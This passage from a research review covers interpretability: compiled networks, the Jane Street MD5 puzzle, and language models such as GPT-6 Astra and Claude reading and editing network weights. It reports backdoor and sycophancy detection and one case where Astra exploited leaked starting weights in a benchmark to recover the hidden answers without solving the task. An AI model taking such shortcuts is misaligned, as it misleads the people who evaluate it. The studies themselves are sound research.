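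The known circuits describe the networks well, but not perfectly. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages had almost no effect, but setting them to zero showed that some of those components did matter. They note that this second method, zero ablation, is widely considered unreliable, but that the result may also mean the circuits are not entirely correct. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on, because when training swaps that constant for an identical one, nothing changes.

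Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the false ones. ACDC, which cuts connections one at a time, clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison of the two, on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) to estimate the effect of cutting each connection, did badly. A refined version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

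Faithfulness scores alone could not have produced this ranking, since they don't show whether a connection belongs to the circuit. Newer work uses the same networks to test explanations as well as localisation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the correct role of each of 163 components in 84 of these circuits, so that researchers can grade the explanations language models give.

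Adding networks to the collection is still difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 more RASP programs and tried to train a network on each in the same way. In 21 cases, the trained network didn't reproduce its program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight usable networks.

### A password check in 2,721 layers

The trading firm Jane Street built a much larger network by hand and published it as a puzzle. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Readers received all the weights and had to work out what the network does. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), it has 2,721 linear layers and accepts up to 55 characters.

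Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student called Alex, went about it. He started with the last layer and saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers turned out to compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For a number v and a stored number t, they compute

$$\text{ReLU}(v-t-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-t) + \text{ReLU}(v-t+1).$$

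If t is 100, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for v = 100, but 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 for v = 101 and 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 for v = 99. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if every number matches. The network was checking for something like a password, and the other 2,719 layers computed the numbers to compare.

Alex spent hours looking for readable circuits in those layers and found none. He then rewrote the network as a system of equations and had a solver search for an input that would satisfy them, but the search didn't finish. Many neurons only passed a value along, so he merged them and reduced the problem from about two million nodes to 75,000. The solver still didn't finish. Next, he worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a program that solves logic problems. After a day, it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then stopped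 making progress.

After many days, Alex changed his approach and asked what kind of puzzle a person would build. A good candidate was a hash function, which turns a text into a number and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, which also fitted a hash function. He put some texts into the network, compared the activations near the end with several common hashes of the same texts, and found that MD5 matched.

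The network's output stopped matching MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex took this for a deliberate weakness and spent two more days on it. He computed MD5's intermediate values himself, searched the network for neurons that held the same values, and traced long texts through the network until its values differed from his. The fault was in the first seven layers, which store the length of the text. The network put a length of 384 bits into a single byte, when it should have used two bytes, 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384.

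Jane Street told Alex that the bug was an accident. The puzzle's designer had meant solvers to identify the hash and then try pairs of English words until one produced the stored numbers. Alex had already tried this with a list of 10,000 common words, but the list was too short. With a longer list he found the answer, "bitter lesson".

The decoded text can be checked, because only the right text makes the output positive. But someone can find that text without understanding the whole network. Once they know that the network computes MD5, they need only the stored numbers and a guess at the phrase. "Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network" gets the answer this way in about 1.2 seconds, without tracing the 2,719 earlier layers. Finding the password also doesn't show that the network always computes MD5, and in fact it doesn't. Jane Street's own answer key was wrong for long texts until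 Alex traced the neurons. Knowing the intended algorithm is therefore enough to understand a constructed network only if it was built without mistakes.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

The main objection to constructed networks is that a method may succeed on them because of how people build them. Alex could merge neurons safely because every weight was a whole number, and he made his breakthrough by thinking about the designer, but training leaves neither kind of clue. Similarly, only the circuits from compiled networks passed all of the stricter tests that Shi and colleagues designed. People may have described the circuits in trained networks wrongly, or the tests may be easy to pass in a network that contains only the circuit.

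Networks trained to follow a circuit have their own peculiarities. Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. They suspect the small gradients are why the simpler gradient method did badly. If so, part of their ranking reflects how the networks were trained and is weak evidence of how the methods would do on an ordinary network.

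A method's failure on a constructed network may still be informative. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which are simpler, so a method that fails on compiled transformers can be ruled out. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on something that only trained networks have.

The best direct comparison comes from MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues. It tests circuit-finding methods on the task of identifying indirect objects, in both a constructed network and trained language models. On the constructed network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better. The trained models have no answer key, so the score there measures how far circuits of various sizes are from reproducing the model's behaviour, and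 0 is best.

| Method | Constructed network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Cutting each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

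Integrated gradients did very well on every network, as one would hope if results on the constructed network carry over to the others. The other two methods' results did not carry over. Information flow routes, which looks for components whose outputs resemble what later components read, did well on the constructed network but was barely better than a random ranking on Qwen and worse on Llama. Cutting each connection in turn was the best method on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than random on the constructed network, so anyone using that network as a minimum test would have rejected it.

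Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for that method because it is slow, which may explain some of its poor results. The two kinds of score also measure different things. A method could find circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour but miss the connections the network really uses, and it would then score well on GPT-2 and badly against an answer key. So the disagreement may show that constructed networks are unrepresentative, or that faithfulness is a poor guide to whether a method has found the right connections. Researchers can separate these possibilities only on a network with an answer key, because there they can take both measurements.

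Some trained networks resemble compiled programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated small trained transformers literally into a variant of RASP and then pruned the result. They counted a program as a success if it gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. One four-layer model had learned to find the most frequent character in a text. Its literal translation had more than 16 million lines, which pruning reduced to three. Those lines average the tokens seen so far, much as the counting program above does.

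The resemblance has limits. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 simple artificial languages on which some model could handle texts longer than those in training. It failed on all six tasks where no model could. Some failures may come from the method itself, which requires replacing part of each layer with a simpler operation. But many trained networks may have no short program, in which case a method's score on compiled programs is weak evidence of how well it would work on those networks.

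### What would count as a bridge

To generalize from constructed networks to trained ones, researchers would have to show that a method's success rate on the first kind predicts its success rate on the second. This requires trained networks for which someone can check the method's answer.

Stephen Casper trained an ordinary image network on handwritten digits labelled by a secret rule. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII* describes how a team worked out the rule, starting at a hackathon. The team concluded that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer respond to images that resemble a particular "1", 31 respond to images that resemble its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. The network assigns an image to one class if either group is active enough, and to the other class if not. The team tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the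 explanation treats as equivalent, and 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Casper confirmed the labelling rule.

That is a real success on a trained network, but Casper knew only the rule behind the labels, which the network follows on 95.6% of test images. Casper could confirm what the network had learned to compute but not how its neurons compute it. To check the mechanism, the team still relied on the same kind of test that other analysts use.

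Planting a known algorithm inside a trained network would provide a better test of decoding methods, because a method would have to find the algorithm among everything else the model does. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained an existing language model to implement three RASP algorithms, and could then read the programs' variables from part of its residual stream. However, the compressed sorting network kept giving the right answers even though it changed how it stored a variable. Researchers would therefore have to check the planted algorithm with swaps, as Gupta and colleagues do, before using it to test decoding methods.

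Researchers could also make compiled networks more like trained ones, one property at a time. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that no single number in it corresponds to a variable, and Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits into one network. If a method fails after one of these changes, researchers know which property caused the failure and can look for it in trained networks.

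Such a series should include pairs of networks that give the same answers by different algorithms, because ordinary tests are weakest on these pairs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report this kind of difference between transformers trained to copy the same kind of text. One program looks up patterns of three tokens, and the other only moves information between positions. Researchers can compile two such programs with Tracr and test whether a method tells them apart. A method that gave both networks the same explanation would fail this test, even if its circuits were faithful.

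## Having language models read the weights

Much of the work of decoding a network is repetitive. An analyst multiplies matrices, looks for large entries, runs another ablation and writes another label. Researchers first tried to automate this work with purpose-built programs. In late 2026, general-purpose language models began to turn some small networks into working Python within minutes, but the weights of those networks had been written by another language model. Results on trained weights are mixed, partly because a language model can often guess what a network does without reading its weights.

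### Readers built for small networks

An early program of this kind is MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues described in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). It works on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. MIPS runs the network, looks for a regular grid among the memory values, replaces them with whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce how they change at each step. It then writes the formulas as Python. It solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. MIPS uses no language model, and it works only when the network's memory values are clearly separated.

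In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of small networks directly. These networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, which sorted short sequences into ten classes. The language model received each row of a weight matrix as if it were a word, tagged with the matrix it came from, and had to predict what the small network would output for a given input. Every training step used a different network, so the language model couldn't memorise any of them.

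The team first taught the reader to multiply a list of weights by a list of activations and add up the results. Its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for some 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. The team then asked for a whole feed-forward block at once, and accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input,

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{mlp}(h),$$

and a classifier that uses only h, ignoring the block's weights, is right 45.1% of the time. The reader had found this shortcut and never learned to process the weight matrices. Its score was still well above chance, so the score alone could have passed for partial understanding.

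Splitting the computation into five steps raised accuracy on new networks to 99%. The language model did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, and ordinary code did everything in between. But this only simulates the network: it predicts the output without describing an algorithm, and anyone can get the same output by running the network.

The skill also didn't carry over well to diagnosis. Kabra and colleagues trained another version to answer questions about a network's weights, and used its answers to tell tampered networks from clean ones. Given one of each, it rated the tampered network more suspicious 81% of the time. When the team started that training from parts of the simulator, the figure fell to 73%.

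### What GPT-6 Astra did, with and without code

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose model could do such work without special training. They gave small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to say what the networks did, repair them or write new ones, which they called weight-space programming.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, called the report misleading because its summary groups together tests that used completely different techniques. In some tests Astra had only the raw weights in its prompt, while in others it wrote Python to analyse them and could sometimes also run the network.

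| Task | Weights | Python? | Ran the network? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 networks |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 networks |
| Repair a driving network that gets stuck | 171,664 | No | No | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | No | No | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
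| Find a model's copying heads and training language | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Right for all 3 models |
| Say which of two models is sycophantic | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Attention patterns only | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Improve a language model at maths | 800 million | Yes | Yes | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The tests without code all involved small networks, and every test on a language model used Python. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the team scored the networks Astra wrote or repaired over a thousand or more episodes, but the reading results come from a handful of networks. Three correct choices between two models would happen by chance one time in eight.

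The test covered copying heads (the induction heads described earlier) and training language, and Maier considers the result on copying heads the stronger of the two. The team removed the parts of each model that convert characters into numbers and back, leaving only the middle layers. Astra named exactly the heads that measurements on the full models had identified. It found them by multiplying weight matrices, the method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

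Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition by rotation, calls the paper cool in a post that Goworek and colleagues quote. He describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research", rather than as anything spooky. On this view, Astra's achievement is carrying out known methods without guidance, the labour that has held back decoding by hand.

The test on maths fits the same description. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats itself until it reaches its limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the output of two feed-forward layers and subtracted it from 131,072 weights. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. Wang, Hsu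 and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction.

A successful repair is also weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same Qwen model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% without touching the direction that Astra had removed. Claude rescaled the last stage of the model, which makes its choice of words more random, and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Since Astra's and Claude's edits both reduce the looping, a successful edit doesn't show which part of the network causes it.

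### The first layer as a picture

In the test on games, Astra had only a list of numbers, and this result drew the most claims of superhuman ability. Each network's input is a 10-by-10 board with five channels, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs has 32 weights, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights correspond to a known square of the board and a known kind of object.

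Goedecke combined the 32 weights of each input i into a single size,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{ij}^2},$$

and coloured the board accordingly, which took three lines of Python. For the Breakout network, the agent's channel shows a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, it shows a maze. Goworek and colleagues explain why such pictures form. If nothing ever appears on a square, training has no reason to change that square's weights, and they stay small. The first layer therefore records where things appeared during training.

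Astra seems able to recognise pictures in long lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the colour values from an image of a playing card as plain text, without the image's dimensions, and it guessed the jack of spades.

To find out whether Astra reads more than the picture, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, keeping the board, the channels and the original prompt. In one game, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them with the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network had trained for less time and used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was reading the layout from the weights. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

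In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra's descriptions of the movement were almost exact, but they all called the game Frogger, and none mentioned that the ship fires the bullets. The weights may not contain that fact, since a network can dodge bullets without representing where they came from.

The third game is a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. In one run out of three, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because they have strong, specialised weights even though the player stays on its row. It correctly concluded that they fire shots. Decoding requires this kind of inference, but Astra missed it in the other two runs.

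A few successes can also make a model seem more reliable at reading weights than it is. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that a model small enough to run on a laptop named three of the original games, after roughly an hour on each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game, it was right in only 50 of 132 runs (38%). With the weights shuffled, it was right in 17 of 116 (15%), so the model does get some information from the weights.

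### From written weights back to Python

Goworek and colleagues got a much better result with a Breakout network that Astra had written. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate it into a Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game.

Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Claude and Astra also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two neurons detect the ball's direction, another four calculate where it will come down, allowing for any bounces, and the second layer sends the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This explanation matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, so in this case there is evidence for the mechanism as well as the moves.

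The network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of its 32 first-layer neurons. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so the neurons they feed switch fully on or off, like conditions in a program. In a network that the team trained on the game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. Astra's network is a program in another form, like the output of Tracr, the compiler described earlier.

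When the team removed all information about Breakout, both models still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation, and worked out that the inputs form a 10-by-10 grid. They also decompiled three other written networks. Two of these played badly, and the models' programs reproduced their mistakes.

This success is hard to compare with the missed mechanics in the three trained games because the weights came from different sources and Astra had code only for the Breakout network.

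### Right about the circuit, wrong about the data

Kundu's study is more useful for judging trained networks, because it repeated most tests three to five times and fixed the grading rules in advance. Claude analysed three small transformers that had learned to continue text in Python, English or romanised Japanese. It could use code but could not run the models, and again it had only their middle layers.

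Claude named the model's main copying head in 15 of 15 runs. In every run, the heads it named all had higher measured copying scores than the heads it left out. Like Astra, it multiplied the weight matrices together without a hint. It did worse on heads that record the previous token, and it never found the strongest one in the Python model because it assumed such heads occur only in the first layer.

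When asked what text the models had learned from, Claude answered "English" all 15 times. From the weights, it estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the others about 26 to 38. The larger range fits source code, which uses many symbols, but Claude explained the difference away. If Kundu had tested only the English model, all of Claude's answers would have been correct.

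Another test used networks that control simple physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Kundu padded them all to the same number of inputs and outputs so that their shape wouldn't reveal the task. The padded shape happened to match a well-known lunar landing task, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then tried a different shape, but it matched another benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. Of these 28 responses, the seven that mentioned unused inputs were all right, and the rest were wrong.

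Even a correct answer can come with a doubtful explanation. Kundu trained three pairs of language models. In each pair, one model gives correct answers and the other agrees with whatever the user suggests. Claude picked the sycophantic model from the weights alone in 6 of 6 attempts. Astra had failed on similar models, but Claude also had the vocabulary and the embedding, which may explain the difference. Kundu then tested whether the attention heads that Claude blamed attend to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model than in the other one, and they failed. When Claude could look at attention patterns, it named different heads, and those passed every time.

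Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models they had tampered with during training. It chose correctly in all 10 runs without using code, but never identified the unwanted behaviour or what triggered it.

### The label-permutation control

A language model may give a plausible answer that it didn't read from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how to detect this with a simple change to the network.

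Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. One classifier had about 127,000 parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence, and in a separate run it gave the correct class for all ten outputs. It might have followed visual features through the network to each output, or it might have recognised a familiar kind of network and recalled the usual order of its classes, and either method would give the same correct answers.

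The control separates them in five steps:

1. Identify a way to get the answer without reading the weights. Here, it is to recall the usual order, in which outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals.
2. Change the network so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer but a genuine reading would still give the right one. Ahmed renumbered the outputs, which moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7.
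3. Check that the network still works. Its accuracy was 82.37%, compared with 82.36% before.
4. Write down what each explanation now predicts.
5. Ask again in a new session, and grade what the model says about structure separately from the names it gives.

For the four vehicle outputs, the predictions are:

| Output | A reader that follows the features | A reader that recalls the usual order |
| --- | --- | --- |
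| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude again found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, so it had read the last layer correctly. But it took the class names from memory and concluded that the groups matched the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. It noticed that "cat" and "dog" seemed to oppose each other, which is odd for two similar animals, but never considered that someone might have renumbered the outputs.

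Ahmed also scrambled the weights within each layer, and Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. This shows that the answer depends partly on a guess, but scrambling destroys the information any reader would need, so the test can't show what Claude does with intact weights. Kundu reordered only the hidden neurons, which preserves all the information but leaves the inputs and outputs in their usual places, so the shortcuts still work.

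A model can pass this kind of control. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks for Breakout with left and right swapped, and for Breakout upside down. Those networks scored about 515, as well as Astra's network for the normal game did on that game. The normal game's network scored almost nothing on either variant, so Astra can't have been recalling a stored network.

Ahmed's result on the renumbered network comes from a single run. Claude had no calculator, and following more than 100,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. But Claude failed in the same way on another network in the study. That network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude took it for an animal classifier. Claude correctly found a "dark green" feature that favours output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was trees.

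### When the answer has been published

Memory also complicates the most obvious way to grade an automated analyst, which is to compare its explanation with one that people have published. GPT-5 can already list the main groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit, so an agent that reports them after an hour of experiments may have discovered them or just recalled them. The published explanation can also be incomplete, as it was for that circuit, so an agent could lose marks for finding something new.

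In Kundu's test on Atari games, Claude combined reading the weights with recall. The networks take the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of a picture. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found which bytes have unusually large weights, and for Pong and Breakout it then matched those bytes to published memory maps it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but remembered no map that fit them, and it was wrong in all five attempts.

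The networks and logs from the MIT tests are now public, so later models may have seen them too. A grader could avoid this problem by using new networks whose algorithms are known in advance, such as the constructed circuits described in the last section.

An agent can also get an answer from information leaked in the files instead of by working out what the network does. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) shuffled the outputs of a classifier of dog and cat breeds and asked Astra to identify the breed for each output. In an early version of the task, training had left some of the network's random starting weights unchanged. Astra used them to infer the state of the random number generator, recreated the other starting weights, and read off the hidden answers. It passed four of five instances of this version, and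 none of five after the researchers removed the leak.

### Measuring the gap between constructed and trained weights

That task belongs to WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani built around small networks. In some tasks the model has to report a fact about a network, and in others it has to repair, shrink, merge or otherwise change one. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. It made one attempt at each of the 1,461 instances and passed 1,218.

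| Weights | Does the answer depend on real data that Astra couldn't see? | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed by a program | No | 100% |
| Learned in training | No | 94% |
| Learned in training | Yes | 69% |

Astra passed all 478 instances with constructed weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on learned weights, and the other two were on a task where it had to write a photo classifier from scratch (counted in the table's last row). In WEBench's "Read" category, Astra had to report a property of a network, such as its largest possible output. It passed all 60 instances where the weights, alone or with a stated statistical model, determined the answer, and 65 of the 126 where the answer depended on unseen data.

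One of the more complex kinds of constructed network had about 20 neurons and contained six counters. Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to start repeating. Two counters with periods of 4 and 6 return to their starting point together every 12 steps, but with six counters the answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, too many to simulate. Astra read the periods from the weights and solved the resulting equations with the Chinese remainder theorem. It got all 20 instances right without running a network.

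Astra failed only 6% of the instances with learned weights when the answer didn't depend on unseen data, so the table doesn't show that learned weights are hard to read in themselves. Performance dropped more when the answer did depend on unseen data, but every such task that supplies weights uses learned ones, so the benchmark can't fully separate the two effects. Part of the difficulty may be that weights specify what a network does to any input, but not which inputs it will get.

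In the failures that the researchers examined closely, Astra had relied on an assumption it hadn't properly checked. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged, or nearly averaged, the two breeds' weights, and all ten attempts failed. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its own breed, 2 for the similar one and 7 for a third. Averaging gives the merged class a score of 6, so the classifier picks the third breed. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works much better, because the features entering the layer are never negative, which keeps the merged score at 10 or more. When the researchers added to the task that the features are never negative, Astra found this rule on its own and passed eight of ten attempts.

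Running the network might have exposed some of these mistakes. On tasks that depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of instances when it never ran a network and 20% when it did. The tasks differed between the two groups, though, so running the network may not explain the lower failure rate.

Newer models are quickly closing the gap between constructed and trained weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took ten tasks and chose the three instances of each on which Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 43% of these 30 instances, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 97%, failing only one. Of the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, Astra had passed 1 and Astra 6.2 passed 14. The selection exaggerates the improvement, because Astra would probably have passed some of these instances on a second attempt. Across all scored instances of the same ten tasks, it had passed 59%. Still, on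 this small sample, Astra 6.2 did almost equally well on constructed and trained weights.

The networks are still tiny. The largest trained one in WEBench has about 400,000 parameters, and none is a language model. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of 42 tasks that includes language models, found that agents still lack the precision to patch or compress them without serious damage elsewhere. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) has 152 tasks on small open language models. Its reading tasks involve working out how a model was made and what hidden behaviour it has, which is far less than working out the algorithm it runs.

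## What full decoding costs and when to attempt it

Language models can now decode some networks in minutes, but only tiny ones. For larger networks, the evidence about how much work decoding takes comes mostly from people who did it by hand, and few of them recorded their hours.

### Months on ten neurons

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve-detecting neurons in one layer of the image network InceptionV1. The team expected to understand them in a week but "spent months". They drew artificial curves and angles to see which activated the neurons, and traced activations back to the previous layer. For one neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. After hundreds of curves, afterimages made it hard for him to tell whether a faint curve was really there. A separate paper, *Curve Circuits*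 (2021), covers the version of these neurons that the team wrote by hand.

*Curve Detectors* doesn't say how many hours the work took, but it does describe how the team spent its time. The team understood the basics at first glance, then spent months exploring further and testing other explanations. For example, one neuron might have been a clock detector, because many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks. Even after this work, the team couldn't rule out a rare second function, and it thought a complete investigation of the ten neurons "would take a book".

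How long decoding takes depends heavily on how sure an analyst wants to be. They can find a plausible label for a neuron in seconds, but one team needed months to gather good evidence that its label left nothing out.

### One circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods developed on small transformers to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They chose multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. To answer one, the model has to know which answer is right and then output its letter. The team studied only the second step, which smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do. The version with 7 billion parameters gave the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

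Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward layers. Even at this size, finding the ones that write the answer was easy, because every component adds its output to the residual stream and one run shows how much each raises the logit of the correct letter. Over 128 prompts, just 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a run on a different question mostly made the model give that question's answer.

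Explaining the 45 components was harder. The team concentrated on what it called correct letter heads, which read from the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. It suspected these heads match positions in a list. Earlier parts of the model would pass on something like "third item", and the heads would use this to locate the third label. The signals that determine where these heads read could be compressed to three dimensions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions.

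When the team replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to position in a list and partly to the particular letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the heads didn't seem to help at all. The team described what the heads do in seven lines of pseudocode, but warned that the variable names are only roughly right. For instance, the code can't predict what would happen with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

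Lieberum and colleagues left much of the circuit unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller overall effect when patched, and the team had no satisfying explanation. They treated each feed-forward layer as a single block and only sketched the earlier parts of the circuit. They did not study how Chinchilla knows the right answer. They call the manual work "very labor intensive" but do not say how many hours it took.

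The few published times are for newer methods. The attribution graph of one prompt takes a few hours, and a simple circuit in a weight-sparse transformer takes about a researcher-day. None of these studies gives a total in person-months.

### How the work multiplies

Suppose an analyst wants to explain B behaviours, each produced by n components, and runs t tests on every component and every pair of components. The number of tests is

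$$B \times t \times \left(n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right).$$

Here is the count for circuits as large as the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit and the 45 components in Chinchilla, with three tests each:

| | 26 components | 45 components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of components | 325 | 990 |
| Components and pairs | 351 | 1,035 |
| Tests for one behaviour | 1,053 | 3,105 |
| Tests for 1,000 behaviours | about 1.1 million | about 3.1 million |

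The larger circuit has less than twice as many components but needs almost three times as many tests. The actual number of tests could be lower, because many pairs don't interact and behaviours share components. It could also be higher, because backup heads may show up only when an analyst removes several other heads together, and 45 components form 14,190 groups of three.

The supply of researchers is small by comparison. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the problem. If each decoded one circuit per day for 250 days, together they would finish 25,000 to 50,000 circuits a year. But the one-day figure applies to tasks as narrow as choosing the right quotation mark, in models trained to be readable, and nobody knows how many such behaviours a language model has. Counting circuits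 one by one also leaves out how behaviours affect each other, and a thousand behaviours form 499,500 pairs.

With automated tools such as ACDC, attribution graphs and AI agents, each test now takes little work. But these tools do not reduce the number of behaviours or interactions, and someone still has to design tests that distinguish between rival explanations.

The size of circuit that an analyst can decode also grows more slowly than machine speed. If the work grows with the number of pairs of components, a thousandfold speed-up allows circuits with about 32 times as many components. If the analyst has to check every combination of components, the same speed-up allows only ten more components, because each one doubles the number of combinations.

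### Searches that stay slow

A clever algorithm might avoid checking every combination. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied when such algorithms can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, like the feed-forward parts of a transformer.

An analyst might want a circuit within a chosen size limit, such as 50 neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this search is NP-complete. The analyst can easily check a proposed circuit by running it. But unless P equals NP, which nobody has proved or ruled out, no algorithm can find one in every network in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size.

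If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because the checker has to show that there is no input on which the circuit fails. This is one reason a circuit can look faithful on one set of prompts and fail on others.

The usual simplifications don't help much. The search remains hard in networks with few layers, and algorithms can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. It is also hard to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that carries an answer from one run to another. Counting the circuits that would pass is hard too, so an analyst usually can't find out how many alternatives a circuit has.

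Some more modest searches are fast. One asks for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. An analyst can find one by repeated halving:

1. Put the neurons in any order. With none of them removed, the network works. With all of them removed, it fails.
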